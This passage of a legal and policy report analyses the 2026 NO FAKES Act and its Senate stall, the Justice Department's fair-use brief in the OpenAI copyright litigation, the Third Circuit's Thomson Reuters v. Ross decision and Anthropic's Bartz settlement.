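| Exceptions | News, satire, parody and other expressive works that the First Amendment protects | A fixed list of uses | Broader right, because the list has no general exception for expressive works |
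| Misuse of the law | Congress should prevent it | Counter-notices and penalties for false notices | More specific |
| After death | Not mentioned | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | Broader |

The difference in exceptions matters most for music. The bill lacks the framework's unclear category of "other expressive works". Besides commentary, satire and parody, it exempts news reports in which the replica is relevant, documentaries and biographical works that do not pass as authentic recordings, and fleeting uses. An ordinary song fits none of these exceptions, so the singer would have a claim wherever she lives. A court could still refuse to apply the act where the Constitution protects the song, but the uploader would have no statutory exception to cite.

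Like the framework's proposal, the bill may not cover scam calls that use a cloned voice. Even if it did, the claim would belong to the person whose voice the caller copied, and the victim who lost money would have to rely on fraud law.

RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* quotes the framework's replica clause and presents the bill as a "measured, vetted approach". The bill is reasonably consistent with the clause, and by June the White House was willing to accept it as part of a larger deal.

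### The June offer and the committee vote

In June, the White House was negotiating to have Congress override state AI laws in exchange for passing the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free-speech groups objected to the trade.

Such a deal could still have taken away performers' state protections. The committee's text provides that "nothing in this section" preempts older state replica laws, but this limits only the section creating the replica right. If Congress put that section into a larger package, another part of the package could override the ELVIS Act unless the drafters repeated the protection there.

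The Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 as a standalone bill on 18 June. Eight Democrats and eight Republicans sponsored it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms backed the bill. SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for it for years.

The committee's vote was unanimous, but it was a voice vote, so senators did not have to record individual positions. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, while Alex Padilla, a Democrat, raised concerns about the obligations the bill would place on platforms. The vote showed that nobody on the committee wanted to stop the bill at that stage, but it was weaker evidence that they would all support the same text on the Senate floor.

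### Free speech and the pressure to remove

Outside Congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the bill, arguing in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that it would add "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. It warned that a broad property right enforced through takedowns would endanger parody, news and criticism.

The sponsors can point out that the bill lists those uses as exceptions and requires anyone who sends a notice to state that no exception applies. Senator Blackburn's office said the 2026 version added the counter-notice procedure to better protect free speech, along with an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. The $25,000 penalty should also discourage wealthy celebrities from sending false notices.

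These protections are useful after a dispute has begun, but they do little to change a platform's first decision. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic fake video of a senator, and the senator sends a notice. If the platform removes the video, it owes nothing, even if the video was lawful satire. If it keeps the video up and a court later rules that it was not lawful satire, the platform may owe $25,000 or more, so most platforms would remove the video.

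The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire. Judging whether a replica is satire is harder and matters more for speech. Extending the rule to cover the bill's exceptions, including satire, would be a simple improvement.

The comedian would also need a notary, and the video would stay down for at least 14 days after the counter-notice. A joke about a debate or an election could be worthless by then. He would have to reveal his name and address to the senator he had mocked, which an anonymous critic might reasonably refuse to do. Some identification is necessary because a person harmed by a replica must be able to sue someone, but the platform could hold those details until that person files a lawsuit.

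The fingerprint rule may also lead platforms to remove lawful uses. The bill requires a match to be "effectively certain", which should prevent software from confusing two different videos, but a match does not show why someone posted the file. If a journalist uploads the same fake clip unaltered and explains in the caption why it is false, the platform might remove it automatically, even though the news exception could cover the post. A news report that includes a few seconds of the clip would be less likely to match because it would be a different file.

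The procedure is a bigger problem for satire than the wording of the exception, because few comedians would ever get as far as a court. A court might use the vague terms "bona fide" and "the public interest" to judge whether satire is worthwhile, but it would also have to respect the First Amendment. The exception is also broader than the one for advertising in many publicity laws.

### From the committee to the Senate floor

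The committee formally reported the bill on 24 June, which placed it on the Senate's calendar. BillTrack50 still listed that as the last action in August. At the end of June, PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* listed the House companion only as introduced. The House passed a package of online protections for children around that time, while the Senate continued to stall, McKinnon (2026) reported in *‘The House Is on Fire’* on 1 July.

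Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that summer that the larger package combining AI preemption with online safety bills had no realistic path through the Senate. PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*, a page of quotations from a video in which Cruz described the meeting, inserts "No Fakes" as the name of the bill. He almost certainly meant the package, because he said he did not know of "a single Democrat supporting this bill", and half the sponsors of NO FAKES were Democrats.

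With no package agreed, Blackburn tried to pass NO FAKES separately on 30 September by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a formal vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. He had supported the bill in committee but said it was not ready. He was concerned that it might cover satire from sites like *The Onion*, or AI-generated images and videos like those Trump shares on social media.

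Under the bill's text, *The Onion* would have a good satire defense, although a platform might still take its video down first. Some of Trump's posts would be harder to classify. An obviously absurd video of a political opponent may not be realistic enough to count as a replica, and if it is, it may be satire. A realistic clip that viewers take as genuine would have a weaker defense, and one of the bill's main purposes is to protect people from such clips.

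Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against online scams. Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings, technical review and committee approval. His reply shows that Congress had examined the bill carefully but does not address Cruz's specific concern. Cruz told Blackburn he was "happy to work" with her, so the sponsors might have been able to win him over by changing the takedown rules.

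His objection also came at a difficult time for AI legislation generally. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The objection prevented the Senate from passing NO FAKES without a vote that day, but the bill remained on the calendar. Neither chamber is known to have passed it by early December 2026. Senate leaders could still schedule an ordinary vote or add the bill to a larger one that Congress has to pass before the end of the year. In an ordinary vote, it would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster. The House would then have to approve the same text.

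If that does not happen by 3 January 2027, S. 4591 and H.R. 8915 will lapse. The sponsors could introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would have a new number and the committee's approval would not carry over. They would also have to decide whether to keep the January 2025 cutoff for state laws. Each replica law that a state passes in the meantime adds to the protections people would lose if the cutoff stayed, which gives states more reason to oppose it.

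## The Justice Department's intervention in the OpenAI case

On 1 September 2026, while the NO FAKES Act was on the Senate calendar, the Justice Department filed a 20-page statement of interest in the consolidated copyright litigation against OpenAI. It urged federal judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York to hold that training large language models (LLMs) on copyrighted text is fair use. The department focused on the claims of *The New York Times* but said its reasoning also covered the related suits by book authors and publishers, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). Both sides' motions for summary judgment were due three days later.

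### What the filing is and what weight it has

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 517, lets the attorney general send lawyers to "attend to the interests of the United States" in a pending lawsuit. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag compares a statement of interest to a friend-of-the-court brief, except that the government needs no permission to file one. Judge Stein is free to ignore the filing. Its influence depends on how persuasive he finds the reasoning and how much weight he gives the executive branch's views.

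The Justice Department had filed a statement in a copyright case before, but its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* in *Authors Guild v. Google* concerned a proposed class settlement. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the new filing "darn unusual" in NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* and could not remember the government ever telling a court so plainly what it thought about fair use. In October 2025, his association had asked Trump to have the Justice Department oppose large classes of plaintiffs and heavy statutory damages in AI copyright suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

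AI companies began to use the Justice Department's statement of interest within days. Ross Intelligence, which had lost to Thomson Reuters in Delaware in 2025, told the appeals court hearing its case about the statement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States’ Statement of Interest* (2026).

### Training as a separate and transformative use

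The department distinguished three stages of AI work: acquiring the works, training on them and generating outputs. It defended only the training, as Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump’s administration just sided with OpenAI* (2026) points out. It also avoided pirated training data, according to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* (2026). The statement is therefore compatible with Judge Alsup's ruling against Anthropic over its pirated library. The authors suing OpenAI accuse it of downloading books from pirate sites, and they could win on that point even if Judge Stein accepted everything the department wrote.

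The department argued that the use at the training stage is "exceedingly transformative". A newspaper publishes an article to inform or entertain readers, whereas a developer converts it into numbers so that a model can learn patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge and use them for tasks such as translation and editing. The department gave little weight to OpenAI's commercial purpose and addressed the nature of the works and the amount copied in a footnote.

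The department cited the June 2025 rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and two cases that Google had won. One was the book-scanning case. The other was *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court let Google copy parts of Oracle's Java code so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones. The department thought AI training was an even stronger case for fair use than Google's copying of the Java code.

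The book-scanning decision helps OpenAI most because it came from the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Stein, unlike the two California rulings. *Oracle* is less useful than the department suggested, because the Supreme Court stressed that the copied code was functional and further from the core of copyright than most programs. A news article reports facts, but its wording is the kind of expression copyright protects.

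The *Times* disputes that the training was transformative, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). It says the California rulings do not apply because the plaintiffs there never showed that AI outputs competed with their products, and it wants the judge to rely on Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent. The *Times* has a good argument under *Warhol*, because a similar purpose weighs against fair use. Someone who asks ChatGPT what happened at a trial may want the same thing as someone who opens the *Times*'s report of it. The department responds that this argument concerns outputs, which a court must judge separately from training.

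Most of the brief depends on that separation. Sag, a sympathetic expert, agrees that training and outputs are distinct uses, but he called the argument "a little bit too categorical". He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced stories that closely copied J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. He wrote that it would be artificial to treat those stories as irrelevant to why the developer copied the books. He thinks courts should analyze each use separately but consider how a developer handles outputs when ruling on training.

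Sag's rule is better than the department's, because a developer copies books to build something, and what the product does is evidence of why the developer copied them. Sag's rule might not change the result for OpenAI, because Sag also thinks that getting ChatGPT to repeat parts of *Times* articles under abnormal conditions shows little about the training.

The department accepted that reconstructing an article in an output and distributing it may not be transformative. But it argued that any remedy should go no further than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief, and that a few anomalous outputs could not justify broad limits on training. On this view, the *Times* could win its claims over particular copied passages while OpenAI remained free to train on the newspaper's archive without a license.

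### The attack on market dilution

The department criticized Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory most harshly, calling it "deeply flawed". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the department's two main objections were that Chhabria treated training and outputs as one continuous use and that he counted competition from works that merely belong to the same genre. The department argues that the fourth fair use factor covers only "significant substitutive competition". In its view, training alone cannot replace an article because it shows nothing to the public, and an output can replace one only if it is substantially similar to the article's protected expression.

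The department noted that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It argued that, under Chhabria's reasoning, she could have owed Hemingway money whenever her later books competed with his.

This is a better analogy than Alsup's schoolchildren, because Didion actually made copies. But it does not show that Chhabria's theory would have made her pay, because he was concerned about scale. Every young novelist could type out Hemingway's stories with little effect on his sales, but the effect on novelists might be large if every AI company trained on every novel.

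The department made a stronger point when it said that Chhabria had discussed dilution "without the benefit of briefing" in a case that Meta won. The authors suing OpenAI have since tried to supply the evidence of dilution that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. In their own motion of 4 September, they described a "torrent" of AI-generated books since the release of ChatGPT, according to the Authors Guild (2026). If the department is right about the law, the number of new books does not matter unless they copy the old ones.

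The consequences are just as serious for newspapers. Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot can report the findings of a *Times* investigation in different words. A reader satisfied with the answer may never visit the *Times*'s website. Under the department's rule, the newspaper's loss does not count against fair use.

The department also faulted Chhabria for neglecting the public benefits of LLMs, which it said "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). One of its examples was that *Times* writers use AI to "conceptualize and edit" articles. Abu-Fadel's *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (2026) recounts that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found that the phrase referred to a freelance contributor to the Modern Love column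 who had not made the disclosure the newspaper requires. The error is minor, but the department offered the example as evidence of the plaintiff's behavior.

### The footnote on the Copyright Office

The Copyright Office had endorsed the market dilution theory a month before Judge Chhabria accepted it in his ruling. The department dismissed the Office's view in a footnote. It called the reasoning of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, "threadbare", noted that she was contesting her removal, and wrote that her understanding did not "warrant deference" under *Loper Bright*. In that 2024 decision, the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and need not accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous one.

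The department was right about deference, but the same principle applies to its own brief, and Judge Stein need not give either document more weight than its reasoning justifies. "Threadbare" fairly describes the Office's use of precedent, but not its argument from the wording of the statute. Perlmutter's lawsuit is irrelevant to whether she read section 107 correctly, though it is somewhat relevant to how to read the footnote, since the Justice Department is defending her dismissal in another court.

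The department and the Copyright Office disagree about more than dilution. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* (2026) explains that the Office considered the source of the works, the purpose of the model, its safeguards and the market for licenses in a single fair use inquiry. The department wanted to judge training separately. Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the department did concede that fair use "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue in each case". But if training never reveals protected expression to the public, few facts could make training on text unlawful.

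### Would required licensing favor the largest companies?

The department also argued on policy grounds that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford license fees, so a ruling against OpenAI could leave them with an oligopoly. It said the fees would work "primarily as large subsidies for old mainstream media companies", which own the biggest archives. Small publishers, it argued, could use LLMs to compete, for instance by generating an image for an article instead of paying a photographer.

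Vivek Shah runs Ziff Davis, a digital publisher that is also suing OpenAI. Shah (2026), in *Ziff Davis CEO*, disputed the department's claims about business and left the legal questions to lawyers. He noted that publishers and AI developers, especially OpenAI, had already announced dozens of licensing agreements. The department had acknowledged such agreements in a footnote, where it also took "no position" on whether a licensing regime would be financially or logistically feasible, and Shah asked what the difficulty was in that case.

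He also compared the likely costs. OpenAI has told investors that it expects to spend $750 billion on computing power by 2030, while royalties and licensing payments in the US music industry come to less than $20 billion a year. A similar sum for news publishers would be a "rounding error" for the AI industry, he wrote. That is somewhat optimistic. If OpenAI spread its $750 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $150 billion a year, and

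$20 billion ÷ $150 billion ≈ 13%.

OpenAI would notice a bill of that size if it had to pay alone. If it paid a quarter and its rivals paid the rest, its share would be about 3%. News is only one kind of training material, and authors, photographers and musicians would also want to be paid.

Even so, Shah's main point holds for the most advanced models. Few companies can afford the computing power to build one, with or without license fees, and the department did not estimate how much the fees would add to the cost.

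The department's argument is more convincing for smaller developers. Mike Masnick, a longtime advocate of strong fair use, wrote in Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) that a ruling against fair use would lock in the biggest AI companies and wipe out their competitors, especially the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A university or small developer training a modest model may spend little on computing, so license fees could be its largest cost. Fees that rise with revenue would ease the problem, but a judge deciding a fair use case cannot design them.

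Sag thought the department had missed a better argument. Societies such as ASCAP can license millions of songs, but he does not believe licensing can scale to the billions of works used to train a leading model. Publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of those works. Shah would reply that Cloudflare, Tollbit and other companies have recently built systems to simplify payments. These systems help publishers who sign up but don't identify the owners of billions of scattered web pages. Because the department had declined to take a position on feasibility, it could not properly use Sag's argument.

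The evidence on small publishers is mixed. According to Abu-Fadel, Nieman Lab noted that small publishers have seen little licensing revenue from OpenAI, which fits the department's claim that the money goes to large media companies, but also that a court victory could give them more leverage. Matt Topic, the lawyer for *The Intercept*, a nonprofit news site and one of the plaintiffs, told Hurowitz (2026), in *Trump Admin Tells Court*, that the government's position would cause an "unprecedented, uncompensated transfer of IP rights" from news organizations to technology companies. In the department's example of the AI-generated image, the photographer whom the small publisher no longer pays loses income.

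### Foreign rivals

The department's other policy argument was that legal rules holding back American AI "threaten national security" and help foreign adversaries who do not follow them. In its view, paying for licenses would put US companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property.

Shah conceded that foreign developers would probably not pay, but asked whether the United States should abandon its respect for intellectual property because its adversaries have. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, made the same objection more sharply in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026). He wrote that the department had put "its thumb on the scale" and was using national security to justify "a radical revision of fair use doctrine".

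The national security argument is the department's weakest. Courts can consider public benefits when they weigh fair use, and national defense is one. But a foreign company may also steal chip designs, and nobody concludes from this that American chipmakers should be free to ignore patents. The size of the disadvantage also matters, and the department could hardly estimate it while taking no position on whether licensing was affordable. Masnick, who agreed with the brief's legal analysis, called the national security claim "pretty weak" and unnecessary. Sag would be surprised if a court cited such policy concerns to justify its interpretation of section 107, but not if they had some influence "below the surface".

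### Agreement with the brief, distrust of the department

Several people who welcomed the department's conclusion were uneasy about its source. Masnick wrote that the department had filed so many bad briefs in other cases that judges would doubt a reasonable one. The journalist Mathew Ingram reacted similarly in *I don’t like it but the Trump DoJ is right on AI*. Jonathan Band, a copyright lawyer, had fewer reservations and told NOTUS that the department had taken "very mainstream positions" in a serious document.

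OpenAI's relationship with the government added to the suspicion. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the possibility of the government taking a 5% stake. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, warned that such a deal would align the government's interests with those of a company it regulates. Brandon Butler of Re:Create, a coalition of libraries and public interest groups, replied that a government trying to make OpenAI the permanent winner would not support fair use, because fair use also helps OpenAI's smaller competitors. His argument assumes the department is right about licensing costs.

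On 19 September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the filing had surprised both the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office. Both offices declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond. Axios also noted that no career antitrust attorneys had signed the filing alongside the senior officials, though they sign many such filings. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward Jr., one of the signatories, called it "historic" on social media.

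If the account is accurate, the department stated the interests of the United States without consulting the two offices that know most about copyright policy. The failure to consult the Copyright Office is hardly surprising, since the administration has been trying to remove its head. The failure to consult the Patent and Trademark Office is more significant, because that office belongs to the executive branch and advises the president on intellectual property. The lack of consultation does not make the legal arguments wrong, but it gives Judge Stein less reason to treat the brief as the settled view of the whole government.

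### Does the filing fit with the framework?

In its March framework, the White House wrote that it believed AI training does not violate copyright law but "supports allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". The Justice Department quoted the first part in its brief, according to Music Business Worldwide, and limited the claim to training "in and of itself". That wording clears up whether "training" includes how a company gets its copies, which the framework left open.

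A defender of the administration can say that the framework asked only Congress to hold back, and that courts resolve issues by hearing arguments like the one the department supplied. The statement changed no law. The plaintiffs can answer it, Judge Stein can reject it, and higher courts can correct him. A statute declaring that training is fair use would have taken the decision away from the courts.

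The case against the intervention starts with the word "allowing", which suggests standing aside. The White House asked Congress to avoid "any actions that would impact" the courts' decision on fair use, and the department then intervened specifically to affect that decision. Complete Music Update's *Donald Trump’s DoJ says OpenAI should be able to do whatever it* (2026) observed that officials had generally said the courts should answer the question, and that the filing made clear which answer they wanted. The actors' union and the film studios had praised the administration in March for leaving the matter to judges, but they had less reason to do so once it was arguing for one side.

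The policy arguments make this worse. Congress is equipped to study whether license fees would crush small developers or help China. It can hold hearings, ask for cost estimates and write an exemption for small companies, while a judge has to rely mostly on what the parties submit.

The defense is right about the framework's wording, which left the decision to the courts, and the decision is still theirs. But the framework did not promise neutrality, and it conflicts with the Justice Department's position on who should decide when AI companies need a license. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the department argued that courts applying current law should not turn unresolved policy questions into a mandatory licensing regime, and it left room for Congress to legislate. Yet the White House had told Congress that its licensing legislation should not address "when or whether such licensing is required".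 If both got their way, neither the courts nor Congress would require AI companies to license the text they train on, at least until the litigation ends.

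## What the courts have decided since the framework

On 29 September 2026, four weeks after the Justice Department filed its brief in the OpenAI litigation, the Third Circuit ruled against an AI company in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, and its decisions bind federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands. Ross had trained a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw, the research service Ross hoped to replace. The tool did not generate its own text, so the decision does not settle how fair use applies to models like ChatGPT.

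### How Ross trained its search tool

Nobody owns the text of American judicial opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in what its editors add to them on Westlaw. These additions include headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote appears above the opinion and links to the passage it summarizes. Editors try to keep headnotes under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but add enough context for each to make sense alone.

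In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who had entered an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language instead of typing keywords. Ross's tool answered each question by returning passages from its collection of about ten million judicial opinions.

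The program needed examples to learn which passages answer which questions. Ross hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, with each passage labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

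Judge Stephanos Bibas gave an example in his 2025 opinion for the District of Delaware. One headnote defined originality in copyright as independent creation plus some minimal creativity, and a question in the memo gave that definition in almost the same words. The Supreme Court opinion behind the headnote makes the point in a longer, differently worded sentence, so the memo writer evidently worked from the headnote.

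Ross's users never saw a headnote, but the company advertised its tool as a similarly priced alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the following year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

### The trial court's ruling in 2025

Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily serving as a trial judge, largely refused in 2023 to decide the case without a trial. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on part of the case.

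The ABA Journal reported that Bibas had changed his view of originality. In 2023 he had made a headnote's protection depend on how much it overlapped with the opinion it summarized, but he now thought a headnote could add creativity of its own. Thomson Reuters was suing over 21,787 headnotes. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 whose text closely resembled a memo question and differed from the opinion. Bibas compared the texts and concluded that any reasonable juror would have to find that the memo writers had copied 2,243 of them. He left the rest for a trial.

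Bibas had also come to think that the fair use dispute was about applying the law to agreed facts, which a judge can do without a jury. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he gave more weight to the first and fourth factors, which favored Thomson Reuters, than to the other two, which favored Ross. The amount used favored Ross because Bibas looked at how much of the copied material reached the public, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* notes.

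The ruling did not fully explain how Ross's copying differed from Google's. Google had also made copies that its users never saw in full, and courts had excused them. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a commentary on Matthew Sag's website, argued that Bibas came closest to explaining the difference when he observed that Ross retrieved opinions much as Westlaw does. Bibas and the parties agreed to send the questions of originality and fair use to the Third Circuit before the case was finished.

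### Why the appeals court called it an ordinary case

The Third Circuit heard argument in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* on 11 June 2026. The judges spent much of it asking whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026). Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross's lawyer conceded that the two products were the same to a user "at some level" but had trouble explaining why that should not defeat fair use.

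Ross presented the case as being about the future of legal AI. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a three-judge panel, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough to protect and whether Ross's use of them was fair, and it had answered such questions about new technologies before. Treating the case as ordinary hurt Ross, which could not expect a more generous test just because its product used AI. It also limits what other copyright owners can take from the decision, because ordinary fair use cases depend on their facts.

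**Originality.** Copyright requires only a small amount of creativity. The court found that creativity in the editors' choices about which points of law to summarize and how to word them. It did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court "gets merger wrong". Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because whoever owned the wording would in effect own the idea. The objection is serious for a headnote like the one on originality, because there are few short, accurate ways to state that rule. Thomson Reuters can answer that anyone may quote the opinion or write a new summary from it, and Ross had all the opinions it needed. But a lawyer who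 reads a headnote and later states the same rule in nearly the same words might have reason to worry.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest published account of the court's fair use reasoning. Ross argued that its use of the headnotes differed from Westlaw's because Ross only trained a program on them, while Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference, but looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

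The court distinguished Google Books because Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead users to buy a book, while Ross's tool sent nobody to Westlaw. In *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle*, the copying had been necessary to reach functional parts of the software or to make programs work together. The court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and Ross had used the headnotes because they were quicker, though it could have written its questions from the free opinions.

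A footnote describes how people at Ross tried to get into Westlaw, in one case with the login of a law firm that had invested in the company. The court said that if good faith still matters to fair use, this counted against Ross.

**Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which slightly favored Ross.

**Amount used.** Ross said that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Since

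21,787 ÷ 28,000,000 ≈ 0.08%,

that figure appears to count all the headnotes in the lawsuit. The 2,243 in the appeal are a tenth of that. The percentage did not help Ross, because the court treated each headnote as a complete work and asked whether Ross had needed to copy it. Bibas had reached the opposite result on this factor.

**Effect on the market.** Ross meant its tool to replace Westlaw, so the court found harm in Westlaw's own market. It also found harm in a possible market for training data.

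| Factor | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Ross, slightly |
| Amount used | Ross | Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

Ross also argued that its copying gave the public better access to the law and that a ruling against it would hold back AI, but neither argument changed the result.

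### The market for training data

The Third Circuit found a "rapidly developing" market for licensing headnotes as training text, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function on the headnotes, which showed that they had value for this purpose. The court did not think it mattered that no outside company had bought a license.

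This puts the Third Circuit closer to the Copyright Office than to Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who both refused to count lost fees for training. Chhabria called that theory circular, and the facts in *Ross* make his objection look stronger in one respect. Thomson Reuters had refused to license Westlaw content to Ross because Ross was a competitor, so it would not have earned a fee from Ross anyway. The usual reply is that the fourth factor protects potential markets, including ones the owner has chosen not to enter yet, and that a court must consider what would happen if everyone copied.

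The title of Mills's article overstates the decision. The court did not hold that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists. The market for training data was only part of one fair use factor, and Ross would probably have lost even without that part, because it had copied from a direct competitor for much the same purpose. Courts have also generally held that copyright owners cannot claim the market for a transformative use of their work. A judge who finds the training of a language model highly transformative could therefore accept everything in *Ross* and still give lost license fees no weight.

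### How far the ruling reaches generative models

The court stressed that Ross's program, which could only return passages judges had already written, was not generative AI. Even so, copyright lawyers expected other parties to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), the Copyright Alliance took the decision as a warning to the rest of the industry. The court's handling of the first factor gives good reason for that worry. Ross's users never saw the copied text, yet the court judged the copying by the product it led to. The Justice Department had just urged Judge Stein to do the opposite in the OpenAI case and assess training separately from whatever the model later produces.

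Under the Third Circuit's approach, much depends on what a model is for. A company that copies a singer's albums to train a music generator and sells the generated songs to the same listeners is in a similar position to Ross. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news is a harder case to decide. A general model that mostly edits emails and writes code has little in common with the novels in its training data, so a court could follow *Ross* and still find training on them transformative.

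Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use, wrote that the court "does a disservice to fair use". Almost any two uses have the same purpose if the description is general enough. The court said that Westlaw and Ross both help people find law. It could instead have said that Westlaw uses headnotes to explain opinions to human readers, while Ross used them as sample questions for a machine, which would have made the copying look more transformative. The broad description was reasonable here because Ross advertised its tool as a replacement for Westlaw, but a court should be slower to use one for a product with thousands of uses.

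The court's reasoning on necessity could help or hurt AI companies. Ross had ten million free court opinions that would have worked as well. A large language model developer can argue that old books and public documents are no substitute for billions of words of modern writing. That argument supports copying the text, but it gives less support to downloading books from a pirate site when the developer could have bought them, because the developer, like Ross, may have chosen what was easy over what was necessary.

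The decision contradicts a literal reading of the White House's belief that training is lawful, because the framework made no exception for non-generative models. At least some training now violates copyright law in the Third Circuit.

Most of the prominent cases against generative AI companies are in New York and California, where *Ross* is not binding. Judges there can follow its reasoning if they find it convincing.

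### The Bartz settlement

Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' class action. According to Mills, the settlement received final court approval in July 2026 and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files.

Mills's site puts the payment at about $3,100 for each work. That implies

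$1,500,000,000 ÷ $3,100 ≈ 484,000 works.

The settlement covers books on an agreed list that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections. Authors and publishers share the payment for each book, after lawyers' fees come out of the fund. The settlement ended the copyright owners' claims over what the company had already done with those books, including training on them. Anthropic got no license for future training, and owners can still sue if a model's outputs copy their books.

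Anthropic had won on training, so the size of the payment needs explaining. Under the Copyright Act, an owner who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 484,000 works, the total would be between

484,000 × $750 ≈ $363 million

and

484,000 × $150,000 ≈ $73 billion.

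Anthropic paid about four times the lower figure and 2% of the upper one. A verdict near the upper figure, even if unlikely, could have threatened the company's survival.

A settlement sets no precedent because the judge who approves it decides whether the terms are fair to the class members, many of whom took no part in the negotiations, rather than who would have won. Because the case settled, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, did not review Alsup's rulings. (Mills mistakenly writes that the Third Circuit affirmed them.) The rulings remain one trial judge's opinion, which other judges may follow or reject.

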